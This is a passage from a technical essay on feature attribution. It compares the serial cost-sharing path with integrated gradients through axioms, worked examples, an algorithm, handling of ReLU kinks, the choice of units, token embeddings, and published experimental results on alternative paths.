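The last term is zero when the two baselines are equal and the two inputs are equal, which is the only case symmetry covers. Otherwise it generally bends the path. The path is said to be monotone, but this is true only if the bend is small. The path from (0, 0) to (1, 3), for example, is not monotone, because feature 1 first drops to about −0.56 before rising to 1.

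Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a tidier example, in which feature i covers a fraction of its change equal to t raised to the power (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)². This path is always monotone. For the window 1 wide and 3 high, it gives a share of 0.3 to the width and 2.7 to the height.

Lerma and Lucas call their own example an "artificial modification" of the straight line and see no reason to use other paths "without justification". That seems a fair judgment of both examples, since nobody would choose either path for its own sake.

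The serial path is different because people chose it for reasons unrelated to this theorem. Moulin and Shenker published the serial rule for a single good 25 years before the theorem appeared. For their claim about path methods, Sundararajan and colleagues cite a 2004 paper by Friedman that discusses the serial rule and the Aumann-Shapley rule side by side. An earlier working paper by Friedman lists both among the methods generated by a single path. So the literature Sundararajan and colleagues relied on already contained a counterexample to their uniqueness claim. Nobody seems to have pointed this out in print, but it follows directly from the definitions.

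The serial path also has the kind of justification that Lerma and Lucas ask for. Friedman and Moulin derived it from the demand monotonicity and upper bound axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi list demand monotonicity, which integrated gradients can violate, among the desirable properties for explanations.

Friedman and Moulin's result should carry over to smooth models, given a zero baseline, non-negative inputs, and non-decreasing positivity, the axiom against negative shares that Lundstrom and colleagues added. Under these conditions, if a model's output never falls as a feature rises, explaining its prediction is the same as sharing a cost, and only the serial path satisfies the axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi's reduction to cost sharing extends this to any other smooth model.

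For other baselines, shares must stay the same when we move a feature's zero point or flip its sign, but full scale invariance isn't necessary. Changes in different features must still be comparable, because the upper bound refers to the sum of the features.

### Which conditions exclude the serial path?

Non-decreasing positivity doesn't exclude it, because every monotone path satisfies this axiom. Lerma and Lucas's path from (0, 0) to (1, 3) doubles back, so it violates the axiom.

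A stronger form of symmetry doesn't exclude the serial path either. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn considered requiring that two symmetric features swap shares when they swap both their baseline values and their input values. The serial path meets this requirement, since turning the window on its side just swaps the shares of 0.5 and 2.5. They found another path that meets it and isn't straight, and concluded that even this version of symmetry doesn't single out integrated gradients. Sundararajan and Najmi had already written that infinitely many methods satisfy the dummy axiom, completeness, linearity and symmetry when features are continuous.

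Each published characterization of integrated gradients in the table therefore uses a further condition. The table lists each of the four by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn under the condition that distinguishes it.

| Characterization | Conditions the serial path meets | Conditions it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Sundararajan and Najmi | Linearity, dummy, symmetry | Scale invariance, proportionality |
| Lundstrom and Razaviyayn: scale invariance | Monotone path, symmetry | Scale invariance |
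| Lundstrom and Razaviyayn: proportionality | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity | Scale invariance, proportionality |
| Lundstrom and Razaviyayn: symmetric monotonicity | Linearity, completeness, dummy | Symmetric monotonicity |
| Lundstrom and Razaviyayn: products | Continuity under polynomial approximation | Division of products by powers |

One result derives the straight line from symmetry and scale invariance alone. In the proof, we first rescale each feature that changes so that it goes from 0 to 1. Symmetry then requires all these features to move together. Scale invariance lets us return to the original units, where this path becomes the straight line between baseline and input. The serial path satisfies symmetry but changes when we rescale the features.

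Changing a feature's units can reverse the ranking of the serial shares. Suppose a model multiplies a temperature rise of 10 degrees Celsius by a change of 12 in another feature. The serial shares are 50 for the temperature and 70 for the other feature. In Fahrenheit, the same rise is 18 degrees, and the shares become 80 and 40.

Sun and Sundararajan had already used scale invariance in 2011. They proved that, for the functions on which the Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik rules agree, only one method satisfies scale invariance, additivity, the dummy axiom, a condition on signs, and anonymity, which means that relabelling the features doesn't affect their shares. The serial path satisfies all of these conditions except scale invariance, which the 2017 theorem doesn't require.

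**Proportionality** is average cost pricing applied to models with a baseline of zero. The serial path violates it in the earlier cubic example, where inputs of 5 and 1 get shares of 212 and 4. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that the axiom looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models.

Symmetric monotonicity concerns a feature's share per unit of change. Ordinary monotonicity requires that if a feature's partial derivative is never larger in model F than in model G, its share per unit can't be larger in F either. The serial path satisfies ordinary monotonicity because it takes the same route for both models.

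The symmetric version also compares feature i in F with feature j in G. When the output depends only on the sum of the features, all partial derivatives are equal, so all features must have the same share per unit, which again gives proportionality. The serial path fails this condition in the cubic example, where it gives one feature 42.4 per unit and the other 4. For networks with kinks, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn either add non-decreasing positivity or restate the condition with small differences instead of derivatives. The serial path still fails because the cubic example has no kinks.

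Proportionality, symmetric monotonicity and the serial path all depend on comparing a unit of one feature with a unit of another. Someone who rejects the serial path because age and blood pressure have no common unit can appeal to scale invariance, but has less reason to accept proportionality or symmetric monotonicity.

The last characterization requires a method to divide the credit for a product in proportion to the powers of its factors. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's example is x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, with both features going from 0 to 2. An equal split seems naive to them, and they prefer to give 100/101 of the credit to feature 1. The serial path gives the same answer here because both features change by the same amount.

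If the features instead go to 1 and 3, the output is 3. Integrated gradients still gives feature 1 2.97 and feature 2 0.03, because it divides the output in proportion to the features' powers, regardless of how far each feature moved. The serial shares are 0.99 and 2.01, because once feature 1 has reached 1, the output equals feature 2, which then grows from 1 to 3.

The characterization extends from products to other models by requiring the shares of a model's Taylor polynomials to approach the shares of the model. The serial path meets this requirement whenever the polynomials and their derivatives converge between the baseline and the input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn say this convergence holds for every analytic model, but the Taylor series of a sigmoid around 0 diverges at inputs beyond π. No method that satisfies completeness, including integrated gradients, can meet the requirement there,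 so the result covers fewer models than they state.

### Rotating the coordinates

Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a forum post from an AI safety organisation, gives a different argument for using the straight line in a network's hidden layers, where the features are the coordinates of an activation vector. We can describe that vector in any basis. If we rotate the axes so that the whole change from the baseline lies along one of them, that coordinate should get all the credit and the others none.

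Read literally, this doesn't exclude the serial path. If we apply the serial rule afresh in the rotated coordinates, only one coordinate changes, so that coordinate gets the whole amount. The same is true of any monotone path method. To exclude every path except the straight line, we have to keep the original path and describe it in the new coordinates, as the post's proof sketch does.

The serial path fails this stricter test. For F = x₁x₂ and a change from (0, 0) to (1, 3), one new axis points along (1, 3) and the other is perpendicular to it. The serial path leaves the first new axis and returns to it at the end. Integrating along this path gives 3.8 to the coordinate along (1, 3) and −0.8 to the perpendicular one, even though the perpendicular coordinate starts and ends at zero. The straight line gives them 3 and 0.

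This matters more when the original coordinates have no particular meaning. Apollo Research argues that hidden layers have no obvious preferred basis. If so, moving every coordinate at equal speed makes the path depend on an arbitrary choice of basis. The argument is much weaker for inputs such as age and blood pressure, because people want to know about those two quantities rather than a rotated mixture of them. Rotating the axes also requires a common scale for years and millimetres of mercury.

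## How would the serial path explain a model's prediction?

On the serial path, every feature moves from its baseline to its input value at the same speed, whether it rises or falls, and stops on arrival. If dᵢ = xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the change in feature i, its value at time t is

γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + clip(dᵢ, t).

Here clip(d, t) equals d if d lies between −t and t, and otherwise equals t or −t, whichever is nearer. The share of feature i is

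±∫₀^|dᵢ| ∂ᵢF(γ(t)) dt,

with a plus sign if the feature rises and a minus sign if it falls.

*An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* illustrates the serial path alongside the diagonal and edge paths, but its experiments compare only the latter two. The algorithm and most of the examples in this section are therefore derived from the definition rather than taken from published results.

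Suppose F = x₁x₂ and the features go from (2, 0) to (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 3. On the serial path, feature 1 first falls from 2 to 1 while feature 2 rises from 0 to 1, and then feature 2 rises alone to 3. The serial shares are −0.5 for feature 1 and 3.5 for feature 2, while integrated gradients gives −1.5 and 4.5. Feature 1's share is negative under both methods because its fall lowers the output. The fall lowers the output more under integrated gradients because feature 2 is larger on the straight path while feature 1 falls.

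### The algorithm

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m short steps. Let T be the largest distance any feature has to cover, and let h = T/m be the length of a step. For each step k from 1 to m:

1. Compute the gradient of F at the midpoint of the step, x′ + clip(d, (k − ½)h), clipping each feature separately.
2. Find how far each feature moves during the step, which is clip(dᵢ, kh) − clip(dᵢ, (k − 1)h).
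3. Multiply each feature's partial derivative by its movement and add the result to its share.

For F = x₁x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 3), three steps are enough to give the exact answer.

| Step | Midpoint | Gradient | Movement | Added to feature 1 | Added to feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (1, 1.5) | (1.5, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | (1, 2.5) | (2.5, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

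The totals are 0.5 and 2.5, the same as for the window.

Integrated gradients uses the same loop with different points and movements, so with m steps both methods need m gradient calls. Clipping stops each feature when it reaches its input value, so the algorithm doesn't have to sort the features the way the serial formula for a single good orders agents from smallest demand to largest. All the points depend only on the baseline and the input, so a computer can process them in one batch. Points on the Moulin-Shenker path can't be batched this way, because each step depends on the gradient at the previous point.

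Equal steps work badly when the distances differ greatly. If one feature changes by 1,000 and the others by at most 1, each of 100 equal steps has length 10. Every other feature covers its whole distance in the first step, so a single gradient determines its share. Shorter steps at the start solve this, and the algorithm works with any increasing list of times.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the shares add up to the change in output and using more steps if they don't. For integrated gradients, they found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the total within 5 per cent, though a translation system needed up to 1,000. The same check works for the serial path, which may need a different number of steps.

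### Dimming a picture or capping its brightness

For an image with a black baseline, the diagonal produces dimmer copies of the picture. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this an advantage, because the edge paths produce images that mix pixels at their final values with black ones, which look less realistic. The serial path instead caps the brightness at t at time t, so pixels that are brighter than t in the original picture have the value t, and darker pixels already have their final values.

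If three grey pixels have values 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, then halfway along the diagonal they are 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4, so the ratios between them stay the same. Halfway along the serial path they are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. The two darker pixels already differ by their full 0.3, but the two brighter ones are still identical.

Capping can also change colours. An orange pixel with red at 1, green at 0.5 and blue at 0 turns brown when we dim it by half. If we cap each channel at 0.5 instead, red and green become equal and the pixel turns olive. We could preserve the hue by moving all pixels at equal speed while keeping each pixel's three channels in proportion.

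The cap has a less obvious effect on which pixels get credit. If the image shows a dark bird on snow, every pixel is the same grey until the cap reaches the bird's brightness, so there is no bird to recognise. The outline appears only after that, when the bird's pixels have stopped changing. The snow would therefore get nearly all the credit for the label "bird".

Lundstrom and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem for integrated gradients. With a black baseline, a completely black pixel gets a share of zero even if it helped the model identify a blackbird. On the serial path, the problem also affects pixels that are merely darker than their surroundings. With a white baseline, the snow pixels stop changing first, and the bird gets most of the credit. Lundstrom and colleagues mention averaging the shares from a black and a white baseline as a remedy for integrated gradients,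 and this would probably matter even more for the serial path.

### Saturation

A model's output often stops changing once there is enough evidence for a label. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates this with a small network that computes min(x₁ + x₂, 1). When both features are 1, the gradient is zero, and setting either feature to 0 doesn't change the output. Methods that use only the gradient or remove one feature at a time therefore give neither feature any credit.

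Every path method avoids this, because the path passes through the region where the output still changes. In this example both features change by 1, so the diagonal and the serial path are the same, and each feature gets 0.5.

The paths differ when one feature goes further than the other. Suppose the output is min(x₁ + x₂, 2) and the features go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). On the diagonal, the sum reaches 2 halfway along, at (0.5, 1.5), so the features get shares of 0.5 and 1.5. On the serial path, the sum reaches 2 when both features are at 1, so each gets 1. Feature 2 then continues to 3, but the output no longer changes.

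| Input | Integrated gradients | Serial path | Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| (1, 3) | 0.5 and 1.5 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| (1, 9) | 0.2 and 1.8 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 1.5 |

The output is 2 in all three rows because raising feature 2 above 1 has no effect when feature 1 is at 1. The serial shares also stay the same, but integrated gradients gives feature 2 more of the credit as its value rises.

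There is also a case for giving feature 2 more, because an equal split doesn't reflect that at (1, 3) feature 2 is enough to saturate the output on its own and feature 1 isn't. If we set feature 1 back to 0, the output stays at 2, but if we set feature 2 back to 0, the output falls to 1.

A threshold has the opposite effect. If the output is max(x₁ + x₂ − 2, 0), it stays at 0 on the serial path until feature 1 stops changing, so feature 2 gets the whole output of 2. Integrated gradients again gives 0.5 and 1.5. Compared with integrated gradients, the serial path therefore gives more credit to features with small changes when the output responds early, and to features with large changes when it responds late. The two functions add up to x₁ + x₂, and under both methods the shares add up to 1 and 3, as additivity requires.

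### Running along a kink

The serial path can run along a kink, where the model has no gradient, as it did when the model's output was the larger of two features. If the baselines are equal, this happens in any part of a network that directly compares features that are still rising, because the path keeps those features equal.

On the serial path from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the output of min(x₁, x₂) rises from 0 to 1 while the two features are equal, then stays at 1. The function has no gradient where the features are equal. Software still returns one, but its value depends on how the network computes the minimum.

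Many networks are built from ReLU units, where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. Its slope at exactly zero is a matter of convention. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) explain in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* that any value from 0 to 1 is mathematically defensible, but that the main deep-learning libraries use 0. According to the documentation of PyTorch, one of these libraries, it uses the smallest slope where a convex function has several possible slopes, which gives 0 for ReLU.

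Two networks that compute the same minimum can then have opposite explanations. The first computes it as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). When the features are equal, the ReLU term has a slope of 0, so the gradient is (1, 0) and feature 1 gets all the credit. The second computes it as x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁), so feature 2 gets all the credit for the same reason.

A third answer is to split the gradient evenly between tied values. PyTorch's maximum and minimum functions, *torch.amax* and *torch.amin*, do this, according to the *torch.amax* documentation.

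| How the network computes the minimum | Serial path | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| amin | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |

Integrated gradients gives the same shares in each case because feature 1 is smaller everywhere on the diagonal except at the start. Shares computed this way on the serial path violate implementation invariance.

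The total is correct in every row, and a result in *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields* (Traoré, 2026) implies that this holds for any continuous function made of finitely many smooth pieces. At a kink, we can use the gradient of whichever piece the function's formula assigns to that point. Different formulas for the same function can give different gradients there, but Traoré proves that each obeys the chain rule at almost every moment along any curve of bounded speed. Integrating such a gradient along the serial path therefore gives the full change in output, even if the whole path lies on a kink. The check recommended for integrated gradients, that the shares add up to this change, can't detect an arbitrary split because the shares add up correctly either way.

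Kinks also turn up during training, but much less systematically. Bertoin and colleagues drew random weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons and tested whether changing ReLU's slope at zero from 0 to 1 altered any gradient on a set of handwritten digits. It did for every draw of weights in 16-bit arithmetic, 40 per cent of draws in 32-bit and none in 64-bit. Rounding causes these ties, so higher precision removes them, whereas the ties on the serial path are exact at any precision.

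How often they occur depends on the network. A ReLU unit that applies unequal learned weights to its inputs will almost never be at exactly zero for a whole stretch of the path. Ties are more likely in max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring filter responses. Early on the serial path, large parts of an image are a uniform grey, and a filter gives the same response everywhere in a uniform patch, so the neighbours tie. According to *Different behaviour when min/max reduce over all vs dim*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, the library's max pooling then sends the whole gradient to one of the tied elements. Some pixels would get credit and others none, although they are interchangeable at that point.

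### Tiny changes and a possible repair

A tiny change of units can also shift all the credit from one input to another. The US survey foot is longer than the international foot by two parts in a million. Suppose the output is the smaller of a window's width and height, which are 1 and 3 feet. If we measure the width in international feet and the height in survey feet, the height is slightly greater whenever the two numbers are equal. The numbers stay equal while both dimensions grow, so the width is the smaller one and gets all the credit. If we swap the units, the height gets it instead.

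The shares from integrated gradients don't depend on the features' units, but they can also jump. For the minimum of two features, integrated gradients gives all the credit to feature 1 at an input of (1, 1.01) and all of it to feature 2 at (1.01, 1). Lundstrom and colleagues prove more generally that with ReLU or max functions, a small change in the input can change the shares disproportionately. Images contain many pixels with exactly equal values, so the diagonal path can also run along kinks, though less often than the serial path does.

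Haimanko's idea of averaging derivatives taken in random directions suggests a fix that needs no extra gradient calls. At each step, we add a very small random number to each feature before computing the gradient. This breaks the tie, so for the minimum, each feature is the smaller one about half the time. With 300 steps, 100 of them before feature 1 stops, the shares would typically land within 0.05 of one half each. Because the gradient exists at the shifted points, all three ways of computing the minimum give the same shares on average. If the noise is larger than the mismatch between the two kinds of feet, it also smooths out that jump.

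The Shapley-Shubik rule gives each input half the credit, and some people prefer that split. Shrikumar and colleagues object to giving all the credit for a minimum to the smaller input, because this obscures that both inputs matter. They developed a separate rule for such cases, but left open how best to pass credit back through max operations. With the noise, the serial path would handle both minimums and maximums, provided the features share a unit.

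### Which units should features have?

The choice of units affects the serial shares only when features interact. *An exploration of the influence of path choice* proves that if the output is a sum of functions of one feature each, any method that satisfies the usual axioms gives each feature the change in its own function, whatever the path. If a model is nearly additive, measuring a feature in feet instead of metres will hardly change the serial shares.

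Pixels are the easiest case with interactions because they all use the same brightness scale. Word counts also share a unit, but some text classifiers use the logarithm of one plus the count instead of the count itself. An advantage of the serial path is that this change doesn't affect its shares. Suppose two words occur once and three times, and the output is the product of the counts. Integrated gradients gives each word 1.5 on the original scale. On the logarithmic scale, its straight line passes through different combinations of counts, and the shares become about 1.33 and 1.67. The serial shares are 0.5 and 2.5 on both scales.

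This holds because g(min(t, q)) = min(g(t), g(q)) for any increasing function g. Applying g to all the features at once changes when the serial path reaches each point but not the route it takes. This requires all the features to start from the same value and move in the same direction. Rescaling only one feature generally changes the serial shares, as before.

Features in tabular data rarely share a unit. A credit model might use age, income and the number of missed payments, so the user has to decide how many dollars of income correspond to a year of age. An obvious choice is to divide each feature by its standard deviation in the training data, but then the explanation of one person's prediction depends on the other people in the data.

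For example, suppose a model multiplies income by age, with both measured as differences from a baseline. An applicant is 20 thousand dollars and 10 years above the baseline, so the output is 200. If the standard deviations are 40 thousand dollars and 10 years, the applicant's changes are 0.5 and 1 standard deviations, and the serial path assigns 50 to income and 150 to age. In a population where incomes have a standard deviation of only 10 thousand dollars, the changes are 2 and 1, and the serial path assigns 150 to income and 50 to age. Integrated gradients assigns 100 to each feature in both cases.

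The path could also measure each feature's distance from its baseline in percentiles. At time t, each feature would then be t percentile points from its baseline, or at its final value if that is nearer. The explanation would no longer depend on units, because an applicant's rank by income is the same in dollars, in euros, and even on a logarithmic scale. It would depend on the population used to compute the percentiles instead. This doesn't contradict the result that no extension of serial sharing is both additive and scale invariant, because a cost-sharing rule doesn't have that information about a population.

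As with orders, we have to fix the units before looking at the input, since units based on each feature's own change would turn the serial path into the diagonal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that researchers should report theirs, including the baseline and the path. A description of the serial path needs to include the units.

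### Moving whole words

Language models turn each token (a word or part of a word) into an embedding, a vector with hundreds of coordinates. These coordinates usually have no individual meaning, like those in a network's hidden layers, so moving them all at equal speed would make the explanation depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

Suppose a token's embedding has two coordinates and changes by (3, 4). On the serial path, both coordinates rise together by 3, and then the second rises by 1 more, so the path bends and takes 4 units of time. If we rotate the axes so that the change is (5, 0), the path is a straight line and takes 5 units.

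The remedy is to treat each token as a single agent whose demand is the length of its vector's change. If token j's embedding changes by the vector vⱼ, with length |vⱼ|, then at time t it has moved by

min(t/|vⱼ|, 1) × vⱼ.

This path is diagonal within each token and serial between tokens. The token's share is the sum of its coordinates' shares along the path. Rotations preserve lengths and straight lines, so the choice of axes no longer matters. The path still depends on the geometry of the embedding space, because stretching the space along one axis changes some lengths more than others.

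With a zero baseline, shorter vectors reach their full length first on the serial path. Sundararajan and colleagues report that training tends to give unimportant words small norms, which is why they consider the zero vector a good baseline for text. Vectors for words such as "the" would then tend to stop growing early, while those for important words continue. Equal speed makes sense if the norm reflects importance. But if a vector is long merely because the word is rare or through some accident of training, the path gives it a special role for no good reason.

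### Do the cost-sharing arguments carry over?

Demand monotonicity is desirable in explanations for a different reason than in cost sharing, where it discourages inflated orders. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that when an attribution method violates it, readers may conclude that the model penalises higher values of a feature when it doesn't.

The same concern applies to integrated gradients. Suppose the function from the earlier counterexample, x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂), is a credit score based on income and savings. If two applicants both have savings of 1, the one with an income of 3 has a higher score than the one with an income of 1, but integrated gradients gives her income a lower share. Anyone who compares the two explanations could think that the extra income hurt her. The serial path gives her income a higher share than the other applicant's.

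Even if the model isn't monotone, moving a feature further from its baseline changes its serial share only by the feature's contribution along the extra stretch of the path. If that feature already has the largest change, the others have stopped moving by then, so its share changes by exactly as much as the output. I think this is the best reason to use the serial rule for explanations, because it lets a reader compare the shares of similar inputs.

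Independence of larger demands carries over mathematically, but the fairness argument for it doesn't, because a pixel can't be treated unfairly, as a small user may be when charged for a large user's order. The property still gives the explanation a kind of stability. With a black baseline, if glare brightens the brightest pixel in a photograph, the serial shares of all the other pixels stay the same, whereas under integrated gradients they could all change.

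This stability can hide an important interaction. Let the output be x₁ × max(x₂ − 2, 0), so that it stays at 0 until feature 2 passes 2, and let the features go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). On the serial path, feature 1 stops when both features reach 1, so its share is 0 and feature 2 gets the whole output of 1, even though the output would be 0 without feature 1. Feature 1's serial share can't depend on how far feature 2 goes beyond 1, so it would be 0 whether or not feature 2 passed 2. Integrated gradients gives feature 1 a share of 1/6, which still seems low but isn't zero.

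The upper bound is more likely to carry over to explaining predictions. If the three households at the well are replaced with sensors that read 1, 1 and 4, and the bill with an alarm that responds to the amount by which their total exceeds 3, the serial path again attributes everything to the 4. People who ask why an alarm went off are often looking for the unusual reading. The serial answer fits that question better than the question of what each sensor added.

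The results about equilibrium and coalitions don't carry over, because features don't respond to their shares. Loan applicants do choose some of their features, but they respond to the lender's decision, which is the same however an explanation divides the score. Knowing which features they can change helps them. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on features the applicant can't change, such as age. Those features then get a share of zero on any monotone path.

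Incentives matter again when people are paid according to the shares, as in the suggestion to base a procurement department's bonus on its part of a change in spending. If the result never falls when a person contributes more, demand monotonicity ensures that nobody earns more by holding back. But the serial rule is still sensitive to how orders are split, so a sales team could change its bonus by reporting its sales as several features instead of one. Under integrated gradients, the bonus would be the same either way.

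The same thing can happen when nobody is trying to influence the shares. An analyst might record an applicant's debts in one column or three, and a tokenizer might keep a word whole or break it into pieces. These choices change how many features move at once along the serial path, so they can change the explanation of the same prediction.

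## What have experiments shown about the choice of path?

Nobody seems to have published a test of the serial path on a machine-learning model, so we don't know how often the path would run along a kink in a trained network or rank features differently from integrated gradients. Researchers have tested many other alternatives to the straight line, and their results give some idea of what a test of the serial path could show.

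### The diagonal against the edges

Ward and colleagues, in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, proved that integrated gradients and the Shapley-Shubik rule agree when the model is a sum of functions of single features and products of two features. Sun and Sundararajan had already shown this for a wider class of functions, but the newer proof gives a geometric reason. With two features, Stokes' theorem implies that feature 1's shares on two paths with the same end points differ by the integral of the mixed derivative ∂₁∂₂F over the region between the paths. For the product x₁x₂ this derivative is 1 everywhere, so the difference is the area of the region. The two edge paths enclose equal areas on opposite sides of the diagonal, so their differences from the diagonal path cancel in the average.

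The serial path stays on one side of the diagonal, so no areas cancel. If the features change by a and b, where a is the smaller change, the region between the path and the diagonal is a triangle of area a(b − a)/2. For the simplest kind of interaction, the serial path gives the feature that moves less a²/2, while the other two methods give it ab/2.

Ward and colleagues made the methods diverge in a toy experiment by varying how much of the data was missing. The ratio between two features' Shapley shares went from about 1 to more than 2, then to as much as 6. The straight-line path gave more consistent shares. They attribute this to the edge paths passing through combinations of values far from the training data, where the model had little to learn from.

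If that is right, the serial path should do better than the edge paths and worse than the diagonal. For changes of 1 and 3, its corner at (1, 1) is two thirds as far from the diagonal as the edge paths' corners. For changes of 1 and 100, its corner is 99 per cent as far, so its advantage over the edge paths should almost disappear.

### Paths that avoid steep gradients

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, tried to remove the speckle that integrated gradients often leaves on irrelevant parts of an image. They traced some of it to places on the straight line where irrelevant pixels have large gradients. At each step, their method picks the 10% of unfinished pixels with the smallest absolute gradients and moves only those towards their final values. Optional anchors force the path back to the straight line at regular intervals.

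They measured how well the shares separate objects marked by people from the background. On this scale 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Images | Edge detector | Integrated gradients | Guided, no anchors | Guided, 20 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (Inception network) | 0.610 | 0.655 | 0.712 | 0.696 |
| Open Images (ResNet) | 0.606 | 0.557 | 0.630 | 0.624 |
| Retina scans | 0.643 | 0.833 | 0.619 | 0.863 |

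The guided path helped on everyday photographs, but on the 165 retina scans it did worse than an edge detector unless anchors kept it near the straight line.

A second test needed no human labels. Kapishnikov and colleagues followed paths from an image through two random points and back to the image. They argued that each pixel's shares should add up to zero, because every loop has a reverse that cancels it. The guided path's squared error was 19 to 28 per cent of that of integrated gradients, depending on the network. I don't find this very convincing. Path methods don't generally give zero around a single loop. For F = x₁x₂, going from (0,0) to (1,0), then to (1,1) and back to (0,0) along straight lines gives the two features total shares of −0.5 and 0.5. The guided path is also designed to keep the absolute contributions small, so its errors may be small for that reason alone.

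Letting the path depend on the model costs additivity, as it does for the much older Moulin-Shenker rule, because the calculations for F, G and F + G no longer visit the same points. Here is how the guided path breaks this, with both features going from 0 to 1:

| Model | Feature that moves first | Share of feature 1 | Share of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ + x₁ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2x₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
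| Sum of the two | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Additivity would require shares of 2 and 2 for the sum. Feature 1 loses half its credit because we added a term that doesn't involve it. Kapishnikov and colleagues leave additivity for further study.

### The path of least resistance

In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) choose the whole path at once. They define a path's length as the total amount the output rises and falls along it, and integrate along a shortest path, or geodesic. When there are few features, they sample many points, link each to its nearest neighbours, count links through steep regions as longer, and search for the shortest route. For images, they start with the straight line and use an optimiser to bend it away from steep regions.

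Salek and Enguehard compared methods that use different paths on 100 images from the Pascal VOC collection, with a ConvNext classifier. For each method, they masked the pixels with the largest shares and recorded how far the predicted probability fell. The geodesic method scored 0.27 and integrated gradients, which uses a straight path, scored 0.21. The guided path was meant to improve on the straight one but scored 0.20. They report no confidence intervals. The geodesic method took about 14 minutes per image, compared with about a second for integrated gradients.

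A geodesic path does not always prevent one feature's credit from cancelling another's, contrary to the theory behind the method. Salek and Enguehard claim that the absolute shares add up to the absolute change in output exactly when the path is a geodesic. But if F = 2x₁ − x₂ and both features go from 0 to 1, every path gives shares of 2 and −1. The straight line is a geodesic here because the output rises all the way along it, yet the absolute shares add up to 3 while the output changes by 1.

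Their definition of length also gives the serial path and the diagonal the same length when the output never falls along either. For the window, 1 wide and 3 high, the output rises from 0 to 3 on both paths, so both have the minimum length of 3. The practical versions distinguish between the two paths because they penalise steep gradients in every direction.

### Fixed paths can do just as well

Of the paths with published tests, the one most like the serial path comes from *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It isn't straight, but it depends only on the baseline and the input, so it keeps additivity. The method uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, to split the change in the image into simple patterns. The path brings in the stronger patterns first, so broad shapes tend to appear before fine texture.

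The table gives their results on ImageNet for five paths. The score is the model's average confidence as pixels return to the image in order of credit, minus its average confidence as they disappear in that order.

| Path | Depends on the model | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | No | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Small gradients first (guided) | Yes | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
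| Large gradients first | Yes | 0.288 | 0.281 | 0.309 |
| Sharpening a blurred copy | No | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Strong patterns first (spectral) | No | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

The spectral path beat the straight line and the guided path on all nine combinations of dataset and network that Kim and colleagues tried. So a method can score well on these tests without giving up additivity.

The third row shows the method from *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024), which follows the largest gradients to concentrate credit on a few pixels. The guided rule does nearly the opposite, yet both methods score higher than the straight line, and their scores on VGG16 are almost identical. A higher score therefore doesn't confirm the reason given for choosing a path.

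On the spectral path, a pixel can get credit even if its value is the same in the image and the baseline, because the value can change along the way. Suppose a two-by-two image has three white pixels and one black one, and the baseline is black. With the settings that Kim and colleagues used, the black pixel brightens to about 0.41 and then darkens again. On the serial path, it would stay black and get no credit. Kim and colleagues also ran a small trial on text, where their method came close to integrated gradients only with settings that made the path nearly straight, so the gains on photographs may not carry over to other data.

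Some recent work keeps the straight line and changes how the gradients are used, so it tells us little about the choice of path. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages over baselines drawn from the line, which gives later gradients more weight. With uniform sampling, the window's shares become 1 and 1, and the remaining unit of output goes to neither feature. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) studies how best to divide each small change in output, given the gradients at that point.

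### Revealing a feature gradually

Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, replace the single moving input with a probability distribution. It starts out broad and narrows around the actual input, and the shares add up to the change in the model's average output. They call the method Reveal-IG. These are some of their results for 1,000 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50 network (the object test used 879 images):

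| Measure | Integrated gradients | Guided | Blur | Reveal-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion minus deletion, ranked by absolute share | 0.080 | 0.133 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Insertion minus deletion, positive shares only | 0.076 | 0.104 | 0.085 | 0.234 |
| Fraction of positive credit inside the object | 0.518 | 0.579 | 0.566 | 0.596 |
| Correlation with the effect of removing random pixels | 0.020 | 0.036 | 0.003 | 0.080 |

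The blur path ties for first in the top row, given the margins of error, and comes last in the bottom row. Even the best correlation is only 0.08, so adding up the shares of a random set of pixels barely helps us predict what happens when we remove them.

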